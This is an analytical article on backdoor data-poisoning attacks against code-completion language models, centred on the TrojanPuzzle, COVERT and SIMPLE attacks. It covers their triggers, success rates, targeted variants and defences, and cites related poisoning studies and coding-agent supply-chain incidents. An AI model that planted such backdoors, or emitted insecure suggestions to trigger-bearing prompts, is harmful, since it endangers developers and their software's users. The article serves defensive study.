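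An attack@10 of 20.42% means that for about a fifth of the prompts, at least one of the model's ten suggestions was insecure. The share of all suggestions that were insecure can be lower, and a programmer would still have to choose one of them. Taking the best of three temperatures also favours the attacker, who can't control that setting in a real product. However, the researchers counted only the type of insecure code they had planted, not other vulnerabilities in the suggestions.

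The reviewers thought TrojanPuzzle's limited success rate made it less practical. Aghakhani and colleagues agreed, and replied that they had demonstrated a new category of attack that others would probably make stronger.

### More clean data, more training and rare payloads

Extra clean data did little to weaken TrojanPuzzle. The researchers doubled the fine-tuning set to 160,000 files and kept the same 160 poison files, which halved the poisoned share to 0.1%. SIMPLE and COVERT lost about six percentage points, while TrojanPuzzle lost less than half a point. In the path-traversal test, they increased the set to 240,000 files, and TrojanPuzzle's best attack@10 was 55%, the same as with 80,000.

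They attribute this to large language models' ability to memorise rare examples, such as a single person's private data. If that is right, a developer should worry more about the number of poison files than their percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion about language models more generally.

Longer training weakened the attacks, which surprised the researchers because image classifiers tend to fit poison more closely as training goes on. On the smaller model, TrojanPuzzle's average attack@10 was 18.13% after one epoch, about 26% after two and 16.88% after three. The researchers then continued the path-traversal test to ten epochs:

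| Attack | attack@10 after two epochs | attack@10 after ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 72.5% | 45% |
| COVERT | 77.5% | 50% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 52.5% | 17.5% |

The researchers offer no firm explanation for the decline. Each percentage comes from only 40 prompts, so one prompt equals 2.5 points. Elsewhere in the paper, the two-epoch figures for SIMPLE and TrojanPuzzle are 80% and 55%, so small differences shouldn't be given much weight. But a fall from 52.5% to 17.5% is a difference of 14 prompts. More training doesn't look like a good defence, because the model's general performance stopped improving after two epochs and all three attacks still sometimes worked after ten.

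Cross-site scripting, the example the researchers use to explain the attacks, was the hardest weakness to teach. They attribute this to the rarity of its payload, which occurred seven times in their whole collection. The path-traversal payload occurred 504 times and the deserialization payload 87 times, and the attacks did best on those two. Presumably, less poisoning is needed to make a model suggest something it has often seen. But the payloads also differ in length and structure, and comparing so few of them can't separate those effects from rarity.

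### Effects on ordinary coding, and attacks on one developer

To see whether poisoning harmed ordinary coding, the researchers first measured *perplexity*, or how poorly a model predicts text, on 10,000 ordinary Python files. After three epochs of fine-tuning, the smaller model scored 4.63 when trained on clean data. Its twelve poisoned versions scored between 4.30 and 4.80, and only one was worse than the clean model.

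They also gave each model 50 attempts at each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. After three epochs, the smaller model solved 17.68% with clean fine-tuning and an average of 14.63% with poison, a difference of about five problems. The larger model did slightly better with poison, solving 34.30–34.76% compared with 31.71% without it. A developer seeing any of these scores would have little reason to suspect an attack, especially without a clean copy of the model to compare.

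Schuster and colleagues had also shown that an attacker can target a particular developer or repository. Aghakhani and colleagues tried this with path traversal. They assumed the victim's files always begin with a docstring naming a certain author, and added that line to every poison file. They also planted the original, safe files without the line, so the model could learn to tell the two situations apart.

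After one epoch, the three targeted attacks had an average attack@50 of 80.83%. After three epochs, SIMPLE was at 75%, COVERT at 70% and TrojanPuzzle at 45%. The researchers give 80%, 80% and 77.5% for the untargeted attacks, so narrowing the target lowered TrojanPuzzle's rate the most. The targeted rates are for prompts that contain the author's line, so they show that the attack can reach the intended victim but don't measure how often other programmers would get the same insecure suggestion.

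### How the paper changed between 2023 and 2024

The paper first appeared as a preprint in January 2023, and the conference version followed in May 2024. The two share a title and a basic idea, but their experiments differ so much that their numbers should not be mixed. Aghakhani's dissertation, from June 2023, contains the early version.

In that version, the trigger was an artificial line that the researchers inserted at the start of the function, and for TrojanPuzzle this line had to include the hidden word. The attacker therefore needed a way to get the line into the victim's code, a problem the researchers left open. In the final version, the trigger is the import line that programmers write anyway. This makes the attack much more realistic but restricts the choice of payload.

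The early version covered three weaknesses, leaving out SQL injection, and used ten suggestions per prompt. TrojanPuzzle also looked stronger in its results. In the path-traversal test, the attack produced 17 insecure suggestions out of 400 after one epoch and 86 after three, close to COVERT's 90 but behind SIMPLE's 123. In the deserialization test, it beat both COVERT and SIMPLE. More training seemed to help TrojanPuzzle, and the larger model seemed easier to poison, though it was tested only on path traversal. The final experiments suggest the opposite on both points. Unpoisoned models produced no insecure suggestions in the early tests, but the final paper reports some for two of the four weaknesses.

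The researchers changed the trigger, the poison files and the sampling together, so it is hard to tell which change caused the difference. The import line may be harder to learn from than an artificial line right beside the payload.

In an early experiment, the researchers tested prompts with and without the artificial trigger. After three epochs of the path-traversal test, prompts without it drew 71 insecure suggestions out of 400 from the SIMPLE model, 34 from the COVERT model and 3 from the TrojanPuzzle model. The final paper reports no comparable figures. A backdoor that rarely activates without its trigger is harder to discover, so this partly made up for TrojanPuzzle's lower success rate.

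Press coverage in January 2023 was based on the early results. In *Uh-oh, there's a new way to poison code models*, published in his newsletter Import AI, Clark (2023) wrote that the two new attacks worked "about as well" as SIMPLE. In the final experiments, COVERT still worked about as well as SIMPLE, but TrojanPuzzle succeeded only about half as often. BleepingComputer reported insecure-suggestion rates of roughly 30% for SIMPLE, 19% for COVERT and 4% for TrojanPuzzle after one epoch, with TrojanPuzzle reaching 21% after three. It attributed these figures to cross-site scripting, but the dissertation reports them for path traversal. The dissertation's cross-site scripting results were far weaker. After three epochs at the same temperature, TrojanPuzzle succeeded on 2 of 40 prompts and COVERT on none.

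## Defences, objections and the security of training data

In the TrojanPuzzle experiments, the researchers added the poison files to the fine-tuning set themselves and checked the model's suggestions automatically. For a real attack to succeed, developers would have to train on unvetted public code, and the attacker would have to get poison files into it. The developers' filters would then have to miss those files, the model would have to learn from them, and programmers would have to accept the resulting suggestions. Aghakhani and colleagues give evidence for some of these conditions and assume the others.

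### Getting files into the training data

Models pick up flaws from public code even when nobody has planted them. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) traced a short JavaScript file server with a path-traversal flaw, the same type of weakness as in one of the TrojanPuzzle tests. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010, and the code later spread through programming courses and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They searched GitHub for similar code, ran the suspect projects and exploited 1,756 of them. They then asked several chatbots to write a file server, and 76 of 80 answers had the flaw. When they asked for a secure file server, 56 of 80 still had it. These chatbots, which included GPT-3.5, are now old.

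An attacker can publish a repository of poisoned code but can't make a model developer collect it for training. Anthropic, which helped run a 2025 study of poisoning, considers this the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of poisoned documents required. The TrojanPuzzle experiments don't test whether a developer would collect the poisoned code.

A case from November 2024 comes closer to deliberate poisoning. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency. The script sent his wallet's private key to a fraudulent web address, and within 30 minutes thieves had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. Scammers had spread documentation for that address across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers use. Chen and colleagues believe this made both people and AI systems more likely to find the address, though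 the scammers may have meant to reach only people.

To test whether this was an isolated incident, the researchers had language models write ordinary programming requests related to known scam sites. Four models from 2024 and 2025 answered these requests, and 4.24% of the resulting programs contained a malicious address. The researchers then gave the 1,377 prompts on which all four had failed to seven other models released in 2025. The failure rate ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 40% of the prompts, to 47.3% for a DeepSeek model. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. About a quarter of the prompts explicitly mention a scam address, but excluding them barely changes the range (13.8% to 48.8%). The tests didn't involve web searches, so the addresses presumably came from the models' training data.

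### Filtering the training data

Static analysis of the training set is little use against COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, so the defender has to search the text for the payload, or for the parts of it that TrojanPuzzle leaves visible. Aghakhani and colleagues accept that this would be easy for someone who knew the payload or the trigger, but they assume that the defender knows neither. This assumption is reasonable for an arbitrary payload but less so for the four weaknesses they tested, because all four are on a public list of the most dangerous weaknesses and a cautious developer could search for traces of them in advance.

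A developer could also remove near-duplicates, since most of the poison files were copies. The researchers reply that an attacker could make the copies less alike. But their main experiments do not include deduplication, which might have made a large difference. For SIMPLE and COVERT, even a basic check for identical files would have cut 160 poison files to ten.

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the simpler objection that developers can strip out comments and similar text before training. This would remove all the poisoned code in COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, but also useful material, because models learn from comments and docstrings how English descriptions relate to code. A less drastic option might be to look for docstrings that contain an entire program, which both attacks need and ordinary documentation rarely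 has.

Other defences look for anomalies inside the model. Deep k-NN worked against many of the image attacks, but it can't be applied directly to code because it compares labels, which code files don't have. Schuster and colleagues tried two alternatives on their own attack, and both flagged too many clean files. *Activation clustering* groups training examples by the neurons they activate and treats one group as suspect. *Spectral signatures* looks for the directions in which the model's internal representations vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along them.

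In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested both methods again, along with the static-analysis tool Semgrep. The poison paired insecure code with an ordinary description of the task and used no special trigger. Improta scored each method with F1, which combines the share of poison it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. Semgrep reached 0.70.

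Semgrep did worse when poison was rarer. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. On a clean set, it flagged 91 of 1,200. At these rates, it would flag about 6,000 clean files and fewer than 100 poisoned ones in the TrojanPuzzle fine-tuning set, where 0.2% of the 80,000 files were poison. This estimate is rough, because Improta's examples were short and mostly about security, and ordinary code would probably raise fewer alarms. But Improta's poison was in plain view, and Semgrep would find less of it if it were hidden in docstrings. The three models in the study were also small and fairly old.

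KillBadCode, a newer detector, looks for words whose removal makes a piece of code more predictable, so it might notice the random words in TrojanPuzzle's files. But *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) found that most defences, including KillBadCode, don't work consistently against backdoors that arise naturally, without an attacker. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) also reports that general-purpose detection methods have serious difficulty with code. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes a defence that intervenes while the model is generating code, in this case Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Such a defence could help a company that uses someone else's model and never sees the training data.

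### How many poison files are enough

The TrojanPuzzle results suggested that the number of poison files, 160 in each case, matters more than their percentage. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this idea on a larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when there were 250 such documents, but none did so reliably with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

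The same study includes a fine-tuning experiment, which is closer to TrojanPuzzle. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These findings support the view that clean data does not dilute poison very much. They don't show that 160 or 250 files would be enough to poison any code model. Aghakhani and colleagues at most tripled the clean data, and SIMPLE and COVERT became somewhat less effective. They also kept the number of poison files fixed, so 160 could be far more than the attack needs or barely enough. Those 160 files came from only ten originals, whereas each of the 250 documents had its own random gibberish. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than writing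 a particular insecure line in the right place. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found code backdoors harder to plant, and leaves open whether the pattern applies to such backdoors or to larger models.

If an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned documents, a filter may stop it even if it misses some of them. In the gibberish experiments, a filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker could respond by planting more. Anthropic regards poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

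It is also unclear how long a backdoor lasts. Companies usually train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. In the 2025 study, more training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors, but the researchers did not put their models through realistic safety training.

### Fine-pruning

A developer who suspects that a model is already poisoned can try to repair it. *Fine-pruning*, which Liu and colleagues first tested on image recognition, relies on the idea that a backdoor may use neurons that ordinary inputs leave mostly idle. It requires a small dataset that the defender trusts to be clean, and it has three steps:

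1. Run the clean data through the model and record how strongly each neuron activates on average.
2. Remove ("prune") the neurons in order, starting with the least active, until the model's performance on the clean data falls too far.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean data to recover some of the lost ability and weaken what is left of the backdoor.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the defence of removing neurons and then fine-tuning on the smaller of their two models, using the path-traversal attack and 10,000 clean Python files. They considered 81,920 neurons and removed 82 at a time, because testing the model after each neuron would have taken too long. Performance first dropped noticeably when 4% of the neurons were gone and again at 8%, so they fine-tuned both versions. After ten epochs, the results were similar.

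They also tested what happens if the "clean" dataset isn't clean, by putting ten poison files among the 10,000. The table gives the attack@10 rates for the version with 4% pruning:

| Attack | Before the defence | 3 epochs, clean data | 3 epochs, ten poison files | 10 epochs, clean data | 10 epochs, ten poison files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80% | 70% | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 80% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
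| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 55% | 25% | 25% |

Fine-pruning with clean data more than halved TrojanPuzzle's success rate but did not stop any of the attacks. It also made the models slightly worse at programming. The share of HumanEval problems they solved within 50 attempts fell by an average of 1.25 percentage points, or about two problems out of 164. For the TrojanPuzzle model, it fell by 3.38 points.

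Ten poison files in the data used for fine-pruning were enough to cancel its benefit after three epochs. After ten epochs, fine-pruning had some effect again, and against TrojanPuzzle it worked as well as with clean data. But it requires 10,000 files known to be clean, and it is meant for developers who can't be sure of their data. Aghakhani and colleagues doubt that a dataset can be small enough to check thoroughly and still represent everything a code model does.

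The pruning itself may explain little of the reduction. When the researchers continued the poisoned fine-tuning to ten epochs without removing any neurons, all three rates fell lower than after fine-pruning. The comparison isn't exact, because each of those epochs covered eight times as many files, but extra training of any kind seems to weaken these attacks.

### Whether programmers accept the code

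Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the victim will trust the model's suggestions "with little vetting". They cite a 2022 user study by Perry and colleagues, which linked access to a code-suggestion model with more vulnerabilities. Participants with a model were also more confident that their code was secure, according to The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026), a blog summary of the research. This makes the assumption plausible, but the study compared participants' finished code and did not measure how often they would notice a line an attacker had planted.

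More recent evidence is mostly indirect. The man who lost his cryptocurrency had spent several rounds fixing errors in the script with ChatGPT before he ran it, so he had plenty of chances to notice where it was sending his private key. The insecure file server suggests that even careful people can miss a flaw. A developer publicly pointed out the flaw in 2012, and others did so in later years, but each time someone replied that the code was safe. Akhoundali and colleagues think that those who replied had tested the code with a web browser, which hides the flaw by cleaning up the malicious address before sending it. Neither example shows how often or how well professional programmers review AI-written code.

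Coding agents write and run code with less supervision, which may make a programmer's approval less important. *Trained to betray*, a report by Microsoft security researchers (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

The other main objection from Yan and colleagues is that a program can do the reviewing too. TrojanPuzzle hides part of its payload in the training data, but the model has to write the payload out in full for the attack to work. The payload is then ordinary code that a static-analysis tool can catch. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also detected the insecure code from all three attacks.

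Aghakhani and colleagues anticipated this. They leave such scanning out of their discussion of defences because a payload need not be a vulnerability. If a cloud company poisoned a model to promote its own libraries, for example, a security scanner would find nothing to flag. This is a fair point about data poisoning in general, but every payload they tested was a known type of vulnerability, so it does little to defend the attacks they demonstrated. Scanning can also miss vulnerabilities. Yan and colleagues later presented an attack whose insecure suggestions got past the scanners they tried.

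The scanner also has to suit the threat. Chen and colleagues ran general-purpose safety filters on code that contained scam addresses. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.43%. Telling GPT-4o to search the web and check every address reduced its failure rate from 50% to 29%. The researchers recommend checking the addresses in generated code against existing lists of malicious sites, and they knew of no commercial model that did so.

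Attackers also have quicker options than poisoning training data. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. It also describes a text file written to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. Neither attack involved poisoning a model, so the attackers did not have to wait for a developer to collect the right files and train on them.

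### The researchers' advice

Aghakhani and colleagues advise developers to choose their training code carefully and to check comments and docstrings as well as code. Later work supports being selective, because known flaws can stay in public code. When Akhoundali and colleagues sent full reports of the file-server flaw to 464 projects, only 63 fixed it. Checking docstrings would counter COVERT and make TrojanPuzzle easier to find, but it would not detect poison in ordinary code.

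They also warn that traditional static analysis is not enough to protect a training set. Improta reached the same conclusion but still recommends static analysis as a first filter, since it did better than the alternatives and doesn't require training a model. Their hopes for fine-pruning have less support, as their own results were modest and depended on clean data.

Finally, they call for better ways to train secure models, or for rigorous testing of suggestions before programmers see them. The case for testing has become stronger. Testing requires no access to the training data, and it can catch a known flaw whether an attacker planted it or the model learned it from an honest mistake.
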